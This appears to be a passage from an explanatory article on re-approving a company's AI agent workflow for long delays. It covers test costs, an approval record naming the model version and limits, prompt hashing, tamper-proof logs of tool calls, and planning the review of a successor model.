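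The whole review took 1,563 runs, 990 of them with version B. At Bhardwaj's estimate for complex runs, the review could cost roughly $8,000 to $23,000, which is a lot for a branch the company uses once a year. A company that found this too expensive could accept a looser limit and say so, or move most of the branch into code and test only the rest.

### Making the next review cheaper

The approval should name the executor as precisely as the plan. The company's entry might look like this:

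| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Executor | Version B by its fixed identifier, with its effort setting, prompt version and list of tools |
| Scope | Moves planned for 6 hours or less; a program halts any move at 7 hours |
| Limit | Fails in less than 1% of long delays; agreed with the head of customer support, with reasons |
| Evidence | No failures in 299 new runs; 9 failures in 153 earlier runs of long moves |
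| Reopen if | The model, a setting, the prompt or a tool changes; the provider reports a serving fault; the branch fails in live work |
| Next review | Begins on the day the provider announces version B's retirement |

Some of these changes are easy to miss. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest storing a hash of the approved prompt. This short code changes if anyone edits the text, so software can compare it with the hash of the prompt in use before every run and stop the agent if they differ. No check this simple works for a silent change at the provider, but the engineers could force 14 long delays every week, which would probably expose a frequent fault.

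The company also needs records of live work. Badagi and colleagues want a team to be able to trace any output to the model version and configuration, the exact prompt, including anything the software inserted, the documents the model received, and the latest test results for that prompt. Narayanan and Nagaraj would also log every tool call and what it returned, in a file that nobody can alter afterward. From these records, an engineer who finds a failed branch can tell whether the agent misread the delay or never requested it. The team can also use them to find new situations for the next set of tests.

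Most of the work in the first review went into building the tests, which the company can keep. It should save the restored moves, the settings that produced each delay, the program that checks the results, and the complete runs of both versions. It should also save the disputed cases, such as a reading that reaches five minutes and then drops, and how the engineers settled them, so that nobody has to argue about them again.

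When version C arrives, the engineers can start with the nine delays that version B mishandled. Badagi and colleagues recommend checking old, repaired failures first after a model change, because a repair that worked for one model may not work for the next. Nine runs cost very little, and if version C fails several of them, the engineers can stop testing. If it passes them all, they still have to run several hundred other delays, including new ones, because version C may have trouble with situations that both earlier versions handled easily. Since the tests are already built, they could begin those runs on the day the provider gives notice.
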